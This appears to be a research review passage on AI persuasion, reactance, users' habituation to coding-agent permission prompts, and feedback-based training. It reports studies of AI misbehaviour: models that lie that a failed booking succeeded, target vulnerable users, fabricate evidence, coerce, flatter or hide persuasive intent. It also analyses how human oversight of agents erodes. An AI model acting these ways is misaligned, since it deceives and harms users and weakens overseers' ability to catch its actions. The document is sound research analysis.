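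People can still misdirect their caution by applying it to the source instead of to each claim. Learning that an adviser is usually wrong helps them ignore it, but does not help them recognise when it is right. In Experiment 1, the adviser was right in half of its final conversations, regardless of its earlier record. People were no more likely to accept its answer when it was right than when it was wrong, and their accuracy on the final question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

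### How soon people see the truth

Learned caution works when errors become clear soon enough for people to connect them with the advice. A driver whose navigation app sends her down a closed road finds out within minutes and can blame the app. Someone who follows an assistant's advice about a pension may wait twenty years to see the result, and by then a poor one could also be due to the stock market, a change of job or their own later decisions.

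Jones and colleagues expect feedback like that given in their study to be rare outside the laboratory. A job application can fail for many reasons, so a rejection doesn't show that the letter was badly worded. Many questions about history, politics or a quarrel with a friend never get an authoritative answer. When people consult an AI because they don't know something, it is hard for them to notice that it is wrong.

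The delay can matter even more when an agentic system makes requests than it does in a quiz. If an assistant urges its user to approve a payment and she later learns that it was a mistake, she may be more careful next time. Reactance, unlike learned caution, could at least protect her the first time.

Some persuasion can also fade with time, even if the person learns nothing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect of AI conversations fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points when the researchers surveyed the same people again. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4. Fading helps someone who hasn't yet acted on her changed opinion, but it doesn't recover money that someone has already sent.

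Caution may also fade. *Asymmetric Trust Effects* reviews earlier work which found that obvious errors can sharply reduce trust, but that later corrections may partly restore it. Regaining trust is reasonable if the system has improved, but a deceptive system could also regain it by being accurate for a while. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues tested people again after the session, so nobody knows whether their participants would have been warier the following week.

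The models are also out of date, since newer ones have replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and GPT-5, and OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 never conceded, and it used misleading statements in 84% of the conversations in which it argued for false answers, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. People have less to learn from when a persuader has fewer obvious lapses. How well they learn from feedback probably depends less on the model, because they also learned from one-line hints.

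Studies of longer series of conversations have only begun to appear. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian adults each talked with one of four AI models once a week for four weeks, keeping the same model and topic throughout. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion. The published data could show whether people become harder to persuade from week to week, but they include only those who completed all four sessions, out of 2,644 who registered, so they leave out anyone who resisted by not coming back.

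## Experienced users who approve what agents ask for

Many programmers now spend more time with an AI agent in a week than most participants in the persuasion experiments spent in total. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, average 20 hours a week with it, according to its developer, Anthropic. Coding agents write software and act on the user's computer, for example by running commands, reading files or installing programs. The agent asks for permission before many of these actions. The users' answers record how people respond to an agent's requests over months, and they approve nearly all of the requests.

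This is only indirect evidence about reactance. A permission prompt is a question about work the user has assigned. It contains no "you must", and refusing it delays the user's own task, so Brehm's theory would predict little reactance even on the first day. The usage records also don't measure feelings, so they can show whether people keep using a chance to refuse, but not whether they feel less pushed than they did at first.

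### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could let it run without asking. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%.

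Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts.

Users rarely refuse the permission prompts they see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97%. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

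If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a careful user should approve 97, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. A better test is to plant a request that the user ought to refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Once per session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

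The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. People who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner, so they may have been overrepresented at that point, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a reason to stress human carelessness.

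Independent surveys show a similar pattern. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who had typically used coding agents for about a year. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. Reviewing code does not catch actions that leave no trace in it, as when an agent reads a file of passwords but still produces a flawless program.

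Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 21% approved by default. Almost half said they read requests carefully. People probably overstate their own care, so the respondents may be less careful than they reported.

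People also don't need months of use before they approve things they didn't ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to decide on every action approved about 40% of those seven.

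Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. About 60% of the excessive actions then went through, mostly because people approved them when asked. This group saw about 11 prompts on average instead of 18, so a large number of prompts can't be the only reason people approve too much. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan compared whole designs and can't isolate the cause.

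### Trust, tiredness and watching

The most favourable explanation for the rise in automatic approval is that people check less because the agent has usually been right, which would be the reverse of learned caution. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57% were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker because of experience or reputation.

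Trust explains other evidence less well. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. If people matched their checking to the agent's record, knowing about problems should make them more careful. Such knowledge surely doesn't cause carelessness, and the most enthusiastic users may both hear more news and take more risks. Still, reading about somebody else's accident doesn't seem to produce the caution that people in the quiz experiments learned from noticing an adviser's mistakes.

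Experienced users may also approve requests because they tire of reviewing them. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and another who called reviewing each request exhausting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that automatic approval had played a part in 80. It attributes automatic approval to people's wish to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't show how much risk automatic approval adds, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

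Many prompts also give people little information to judge by. The same paper describes a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. Reading a request more carefully doesn't help someone who can't tell a good one from a bad one.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its permission requests, so they haven't simply become compliant. However, a plan is easier to understand than a command, and people can reject a plan because they prefer another design, without thinking about danger. The comparison suggests that people will still refuse requests about things they care about and can assess.

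The prompts irritate users in these accounts, and this irritation may be reactance. If a user feels that constant questions limit how she can work, the direct way to restore her freedom is to switch them off, much as people try to get around apps that lock them out of distractions. The agent can then act without asking her. Nobody has measured whether the irritation is reactance or impatience, but either would weaken a safeguard meant to protect users.

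Anthropic favours the explanation that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The higher interruption rate and the surveys support this. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analysed coding sessions from real users, found that people corrected the agent after a turn more often than they interrupted it. They still pushed back when the agent wrote all the code.

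But interruptions can increase without users becoming more watchful. A user who approves each step can object by refusing, but once she lets the agent act without approval, she can stop it mid-task only by interrupting. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Users interrupt agents mostly for practical reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort half a million interruptions and found that users most often stepped in to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In 7% of cases, users wanted to take the next step themselves, which is the common reason closest to defending a freedom. Wu and colleagues' respondents likewise intervened more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

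Watching an agent therefore seems to work well for keeping it on task but less well for preventing harm, because it can delete a file or send a message before anyone reacts. The longest stretches of work in Claude Code exceeded 45 minutes by January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so many users would have trouble finding a harmful action afterwards.

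### Who is still there after 750 sessions

These explanations all assume that individual users change. The difference between new and experienced users could also arise because cautious people stop using the agent or use it less. Anthropic's comparison covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are unlikely to resemble the typical beginner.

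A simple example shows how strong this selection would have to be. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always let the agent run without asking, 80 never do, and nobody changes. If all 20 of the first group but only 30 of the second reach 750 sessions, the share of automatic approval among those who remain is 20 in 50, or 40%. Selection could thus produce the whole increase if users who approve automatically were about 2.7 times as likely as the others to become heavy users. That difference is large but not absurd, because sessions go faster without prompts.

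Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that selection could have a large effect. Differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much independence they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for only 2%. But selection is unlikely to explain everything, since a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they themselves had become less careful.

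Rapid growth makes averages over all users hard to interpret too. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so at least four in five of its users that summer had not been active at the start of the year. An overall approval rate from such a period would mostly describe newcomers, and the rise from 93% to 97% at Anthropic may be partly due to changes in who the users were.

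### Habituation to warnings

Research on security warnings helps explain how people can stop responding to a request without deciding to trust it. Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. Without any conscious decision, the brain compares a new warning with its memory of earlier ones and gives the new one less attention if they match.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that followed the same people over time. In one, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for half an hour a day on five consecutive days and looked at computer warnings and other images. As a warning was repeated, activity in the visual areas of their brains fell and their eyes paused at fewer points on the screen. The researchers also mixed in new images, which let them distinguish habituation from tiredness. Attention partly recovered overnight,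 but not enough to make up for the decline during the week.

The other experiment measured behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and rated phone apps from a store that the researchers had secretly built. Their instructions were never to install an app that asked to do any of four things, such as charge purchases to their credit card or delete their photos. They had to pass a quiz on these four things before starting. They saw only about five permission warnings per weekday.

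The share of dangerous apps that students rejected fell from 87% to 64%. It fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in colour, layout or movement.

The final 21-point gap between the two groups is good evidence of habituation, because students in both had the same experience of harmless installations and differed only in how their warnings looked. The students may also have sensibly learned that ignoring a warning did them no harm, which could explain part of the decline. They were still worried about the four permissions at the end of the study, when they rated their concern at 6 out of 7.

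Developers show the same combination of high concern and low resistance. Most of Wu and colleagues' respondents were very concerned about agents leaking secrets or running unsafe commands, but those who were more concerned did not use safeguards more. Users of coding agents may also habituate faster than the students did, because they can face dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues review, only 14% of people immediately noticed that the contents of a familiar message had changed. A similar share of Anthropic's testers, 13.6%, refused the planted command, but the tasks were too different for the similarity to mean much.

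Habituation would also prevent reactance, because users can't see a request as a threat to their freedom if they no longer read it. After a few hundred requests, an agent would not need gentle phrasing to avoid reactance.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these processes probably operate at once. They have different implications, though, because well-earned trust needs no remedy, while habituation calls for fewer or more varied prompts. The following observations would help to separate them:

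| Explanation | What researchers should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Trust in the agent's record | Users check more after the agent damages their own work, and less after a more reliable model replaces it |
| Tiredness | Users catch more planted commands after a rest, even if the prompts look the same |
| Habituation | Users catch more planted commands as soon as the prompt looks different, even late in a long session |
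| A shift to watching | Users who let the agent run stop planted harmful actions in time, about as often as attentive users refuse them |
| Selection | The people who become heavy users were already checking less in their first week |

Anthropic's data fit none of these rows exactly. Anthropic reports that the longest stretches of unsupervised work lengthened smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which is some evidence that trust in better models is not the only cause. But the length of these stretches also depends on how fast the model works and how hard the task is. The decline among the paid testers fits both tiredness and habituation. Repeating that experiment with experienced users, on several days and with prompts that vary in appearance, would settle much of the question.

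A company with usage records could test for selection without a new experiment by following each person from the first session and comparing those who stayed with those who left. The averages by experience that Anthropic published don't allow this comparison. They also don't show whether the people who approve automatically are the same people who interrupt. One group of experienced users might do most of the watching while another does hardly any.

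### Politeness to a familiar machine

As people get used to a system, they might also come to see it less as someone with aims, and its requests might then feel less like pressure. Reeves and Nass thought that time and experience would make no difference. They argued that people respond socially to computers because human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, and that a few decades are too short to change that.

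Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this by repeating one of the original experiments, from 1994. People tend to rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for the rating, and the experiment tested whether they do the same for a computer. A desktop computer taught participants 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test and then praised its own teaching. Participants rated its performance either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room.

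In 1994, the ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. In the new study, they averaged 5.7 on both. The 1994 comparison involved only 20 people and found a very large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. With 132 people, Heyselaar would almost certainly have detected an effect that large, but a small effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations could still exist.

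Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. Participants in the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a machine that commented on its own performance was new to them. People now see desktop computers as tools. If that is right, today's chatbots and robots may also lose their social effect once people are used to them.

Another possible explanation is that participants were polite in both rooms because, as Heyselaar notes, people now assume computers share data. The ratings are consistent with this, since 5.7 is closer to the polite score from 1994 than to the frank one, though scores from different countries and decades may not be comparable. The 1994 result may also have been a fluke or a large overestimate, as results from groups of ten often are, in which case there was little politeness to begin with.

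The novelty account also fits poorly with some of the studies cited in its favour. Heyselaar lists a voice navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot in 2016 as new enough to prompt social responses, and a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 as too familiar. But few people had much experience with chatbots in 2003. Unless researchers measure novelty before they know the result, almost any pattern of results could fit the account.

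Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence that novelty wears off. Heyselaar describes research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people talked repeatedly with a chatbot over three weeks and rated it less likeable, believable and intimate each time. Neither result concerns resistance to requests, and people can get bored with a chatbot without seeing it as any less of an agent.

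*Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 study, offers a comparison across a shorter period. It tested chatbots that wrote in a more human conversational style. The style still increased people's sense of dealing with a social partner, but the effects were generally smaller than in the earlier study.

Even if perceived agency fades, people may not become easier to influence. They might feel less threatened by a machine's orders, but they might also feel less obliged to be polite to it. Politeness probably kept more people talking to the companion chatbot Jessie than reactance did, so people who feel less of it could find a chatbot easier to leave. A user who thinks of her coding agent as a tool should have no qualms about interrupting it, which may be another small reason experienced users interrupt more often.

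Unlike desktop computers, AI agents also gain abilities every few months and take on longer tasks with less guidance, which could stop perceived agency from fading. The computer in Heyselaar's study did nothing its predecessor hadn't done in 1994, but a user may have more reason to see aims in her agent after a year than in the first week.

### Reactance over months

Few studies, if any, have measured reactance to the same AI system over months. Such a study would ask the same users at intervals how threatened and angry the system's requests made them feel, and record what they did in response. It would also have to keep questioning people who stopped using the system, because they may be the ones who felt most reactance. Some requests should push users towards something they don't want, because routine permission prompts give them little to resist.

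Approval rates can't replace these measurements. A steady rate of 97% could come from people who never felt pushed, people who felt pushed at first but got used to it, or people who still feel pushed and click "approve" anyway. The last possibility is realistic because, in the experiments with robots and thermostats, what people felt often had no detectable effect on what they did.

Approval rates will also cover less of what agents do. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have by default used an automated check instead of asking the user about each action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes ways to reduce or skip approval prompts in GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Codex. An automated check may well catch more dangerous commands than a tired user would, but it removes most of the user's chances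 to notice a request, object to it and refuse.

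## Models that learn from people's reactions

People's resistance to an AI system may change as they get used to it, but the system can change too. Developers train models partly on people's reactions, so a model could learn to phrase its requests in whatever way people object to least, even if nobody intends this. This training does seem to make models more agreeable, but the most persuasive models seem to rely mainly on giving people a lot of information.

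### A chatbot that comes round to the user's view

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. The chatbot gave a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. With about half of the participants, it then moved towards that opinion, stressing only the benefits if they were supporters and only the risks if they were sceptics. With the others, it kept presenting both sides. Sun and Wang also varied whether it praised participants warmly or stayed neutral and professional.

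People felt less reactance towards the chatbot that moved towards their view (2.09 on average) than towards the balanced one (2.75). The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, roughly half the gap in anger between Cox and colleagues' direct and polite chatbots. Praise had no detectable effect on reactance, so agreement seems to have mattered more.

Sun and Wang write that they calculated the scores by adding up standardised ratings of anger and negative thoughts, but such scores would average about zero. The published averages best match the ratings on the anger questions, which averaged 2.40 on a scale from 1 to 7. If they are anger ratings, neither chatbot made people very angry. Sun and Wang didn't ask whether participants felt that their freedom was threatened.

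People found the balanced chatbot more irritating than the one that agreed with them, even though it only kept mentioning the other side and didn't argue against anyone. A model that learned to avoid even this mild irritation would become one-sided. But the experiment can't show how a persuader might avoid reactance, because the agreeable chatbot avoided it by not trying to change anyone's mind.

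Sun and Wang then tested whether lower reactance could account for greater trust. They measured how reliable and expert the chatbot seemed, how emotionally attached people felt to it, and whether they intended to keep using it. The estimated effect through reactance was 0.25 for perceived reliability (95% interval from 0.08 to 0.42), 0.15 for intended use (0.05 to 0.28), and –0.01 for emotional trust (–0.07 to 0.04). These figures support an effect on only the first two, although Sun and Wang conclude that reactance helped to explain all three. Participants rated their reactance and trust in the same questionnaire, so liking the chatbot could have affected both ratings.

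When the chatbot praised people, agreeing with them made it seem less authentic (3.55, compared with 4.03 for the balanced version). When it was neutral, agreeing made it seem more authentic (4.09, compared with 3.71). Sun and Wang argue that this pattern carried over to trust, but the evidence is weak. The pattern was only just significant, and the interval for its effect on perceived reliability barely excludes zero. For the other two kinds of trust, the published intervals are narrower than their standard errors would allow. The paper also reports the effects on trust as paths through other ratings, not as differences in average trust between the groups.

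Many people seem not to have noticed the neutral chatbot adapting to them. One participant saw that it agreed with him but put this down to "making good points". Among those who got praise as well as agreement, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". Agreement without praise may therefore avoid both reactance and the suspicion that flattery can arouse.

### How training could reduce reactance by accident

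A model could learn to behave like this without any concept of reactance. Developers often adjust models through reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high score, called a reward, more likely in future. The reward may depend on paid raters' judgments, users' thumbs-up clicks or what users do next. Suppose an assistant words the same request in many ways, and some of them annoy people. If annoyed people give lower ratings or refuse more often, those wordings earn less reward and become rarer. Similarly, moths can evolve good camouflage without understanding how birds see.

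The differences between wordings can be small. Imagine that 30% of people accept a request in one wording and 34% accept it in another. This is about the size of gap that research on commanding language suggests. A conventional statistical test allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of conversations it needs with each wording is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.34 × 0.66) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 2,100.

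A salesperson who talked to 20 customers a day would need more than 200 working days to hold that many conversations with each wording. A service that made a million such requests a day would need about six minutes. Detecting a gap of one percentage point, between 30% and 31%, would take about 33,000 conversations with each wording, which the same service could hold in less than two hours. The example shows how quickly a widely used service could gather evidence that no individual persuader would ever have, although reinforcement learning doesn't involve running this test.

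Whether training reduces reactance depends on what the developer rewards. In many of the experiments with robots and thermostats, people felt annoyed but complied about as often as others did. Rewarding a model when people comply would therefore do little to discourage it from annoying them, and rewarding it for high ratings would do more. Rewarding the number of messages could even train a chatbot to provoke people, since people who were angry with the companion chatbot Jessie sent more messages.

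Training also doesn't depend on why a wording succeeds. The version that 34% of people accept might be less annoying, or it might be clearer, more informative or false. So if a model becomes more persuasive, that isn't evidence that it has learned to avoid reactance.

### Training on real and simulated users

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart-shaped "Love" reaction from users. They then combined its predictions with scores for helpfulness and safety to form the reward for training another model. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than a version trained without them. A version with a heavier weight received 28% more.

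Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase means 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Detecting that increase with the same statistical test would take nearly 230,000 replies per version, about a hundred times as many as in the example above. Rare reactions are much less informative than a yes or no to every request, but a company with Meta's traffic can still learn from them.

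The model mostly became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model that predicted hearts also gave low scores to some legitimate refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and by 16% in the other.

Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, and the more heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye for no reason. It had learned to end conversations because people often send a heart at the end of one. Companion chatbots that ask people to stay do almost the opposite. Han and colleagues didn't measure reactance, so it is unclear whether users felt less pushed or just liked the cheerful tone.

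OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o. Sun and Wang report that the company withdrew an update that had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable" and acknowledged that it had optimised for short-term user satisfaction.

Training can also lead a model to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

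Something similar could happen with reactance. A model trained on real reactions might learn to press only the people who don't push back, who may include those who feel uncertain. Complaints would then fall while the most vulnerable users were still under pressure. Williams and colleagues didn't test this. The vulnerable users in their study wanted encouragement, so the model indulged them rather than pressing them.

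The researchers' attempts to prevent the harmful behaviour sometimes made it harder to spot. In another setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. When the researchers had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Users will eventually discover that they have no ticket, but they may never learn that the assistant questioned their plans because its booking tool was broken.

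The simulations show what a model can learn from feedback of this kind, but they don't measure how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough for harmful behaviour to emerge, so their result depends less on how realistic the simulations are. Most of the experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model, but harmful behaviour also emerged in models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

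Reinforcement learning can also make models pushier. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Another language model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much that probability rose.

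Training made the prosecutors much more persuasive. When a sceptical juror began at a 10% probability of conviction, the smaller model raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 points afterwards. But the models also invented more evidence, going from about one fabricated claim per case to more than six. They also became more coercive, using lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". These tendencies were stronger when the juror was sceptical.

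Reactance theory suggests that real jurors would resent being told what to believe. The simulated juror seems not to have reacted this way, since coercion was associated with larger shifts in its belief. A model learns to avoid pressure only if using it lowers the model's reward in training. A persuader trained on simulated people who never take offence could therefore be clumsier and easier to resist than one trained on real users.

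*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses simulated listeners that are instructed to end a stalled conversation, for example when the persuader applies "pressure without new substance". This penalizes empty pressure, but the listeners' behavior resembles impatience more than reactance, because a person who feels reactance may object to pressure even when it comes with new arguments.

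### Information and persuasion

If models became persuasive mainly by avoiding reactance, the gentlest approaches should work best on people. The largest experiments don't support this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers compared how much different changes to the models increased persuasion:

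| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasiveness, openly available models | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies by predicted persuasiveness, companies' own chat models | 0.6 |
| Asking for facts and evidence instead of just asking the model to be persuasive | 2.3 |
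| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but differences in later training could matter more than size. Among models that companies had already trained in their own ways, size had a small effect, and possibly none. A company could therefore make its model considerably more persuasive without making it larger.

Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than this basic instruction. Moral reframing connects a policy to the listener's values, and deep canvassing relies on open questions and listening without judgement. Deep canvassing should provoke little reactance, so its poor result suggests that a gentle approach isn't enough to persuade people.

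The researchers also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that companies had trained themselves. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The experiments that selected replies by predicted persuasiveness come closest to testing the training argument on real people. A model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. In openly available models, selecting replies this way raised persuasion by 2.3 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain.

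This estimate is rough, because an extra claim may matter more in a conversation with few claims. But it suggests that the selected replies were also better in some other way. They may have been less irritating, or had clearer arguments or more relevant facts. Since nobody measured reactance, the experiment doesn't show which.

More persuasive conversations also tended to be less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to provide facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded, since telling a model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive.

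### Slower and shorter replies

Kobi Hackenburg also led later experiments comparing AI models with elite debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the models were 4.1 points more persuasive even after the debaters had practised against one of them. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Before practising, the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half.

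When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, its estimated advantage over them fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 better. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

This is fairly strong evidence that avoiding reactance was not the main source of the AI's advantage. A model can be polite in 50 words, so if people had been responding mainly to its manner, it should have kept part of its lead. However, besides containing less information, the short, slow replies may have made the AI less pleasant to talk to, which could explain some of its lost influence. On 100-point scales, ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much people had learned fell by about 12 points, and ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points.

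The AI also used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, whereas in the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more. Newer models may have become less insistent, which would fit the training argument. But the tasks and the human persuaders also differed between the two studies, and adjusting for emphatic words did not reduce the AI's advantage.

Information seems less important for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions. The two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, also tested whether people would support the organisations behind the petitions. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

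In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. The one that focused on information about the issue changed attitudes the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others increased signatures the most, by 23.7 points. Across the experimental conditions, the effect on attitudes did not predict the effect on signing. But the first experiment had only 15 conditions to compare and the second had eight, so a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed.

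Reactance is more plausible here than in the studies of attitudes, but these results don't show that it had an effect. All eight strategies worked, and the differences between most of them were small. The conversations also increased signing most among people who already supported the cause. Those people had little reason to feel pushed, because the AI was asking them to act on a view they already held.

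### Measuring reactance and information together

Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that measures reactance and counts factual claims in the same conversations. Few studies, if any, have done this. In the comparison with debaters, participants reported whether they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood, but these ratings are poor substitutes for measures of anger and perceived threats to freedom, because someone can find a conversation dull without feeling pushed.

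The two explanations may also overlap, because information may arouse little reactance. People who are given a fact, rather than told "you must", can draw their own conclusion, or at least seem to. The fact-based chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure experiment persuaded people while arousing little anger, but the experiment didn't compare conversations containing many facts with those containing few, so it can't show whether the facts kept anger low.

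Other recent work suggests that pleasing people and persuading them are partly separate skills. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a neutral assistant that didn't tailor its replies was the most persuasive, and adding either warmth or tailoring alone made it less so. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found sycophancy in nearly all the spoken conversations it studied. The sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but not how much their opinions changed. Sun and Wang likewise detected no overall change in attitudes, even though agreement had reduced reactance.

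If this pattern holds, training a model to satisfy users would mainly make it agreeable, while training it to change their minds would mainly make it give more information, true or not. The division may not be that neat, because flattery was associated with more success in Jones and colleagues' quiz conversations.

Hiding an attempt to persuade can also make it less effective. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested shopping assistants that promoted sponsored products, which made up one in five of the products on display. An assistant told to conceal its persuasive intent got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored product, about twice the 20% expected by chance but substantially less than when the assistant didn't have to hide its intent. An assistant trained only to sell might therefore learn to promote products openly, which people could at least notice and resist.

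A better experiment would vary the number of facts and the wording independently, so that some people got many facts with commands and others got few facts with suggestions. It would measure anger, perceived threats to freedom and a choice with real consequences. If gentle wording increased compliance only when it reduced perceived threat, that would be good evidence that avoiding reactance makes AI more persuasive. If only the number of facts mattered, developers would gain little besides happier users from training models to avoid reactance.

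### Developers' rules against manipulation

Developers also set rules that should limit what models learn from people's reactions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, aims partly to prevent serious harm to users. OpenAI's rules that year also prohibited using its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. They required the assistant to avoid sycophancy and push back politely when a request went against the user's interests.

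Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory warning level for harmful manipulation to its framework for managing severe risks. The level is meant to identify models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour.

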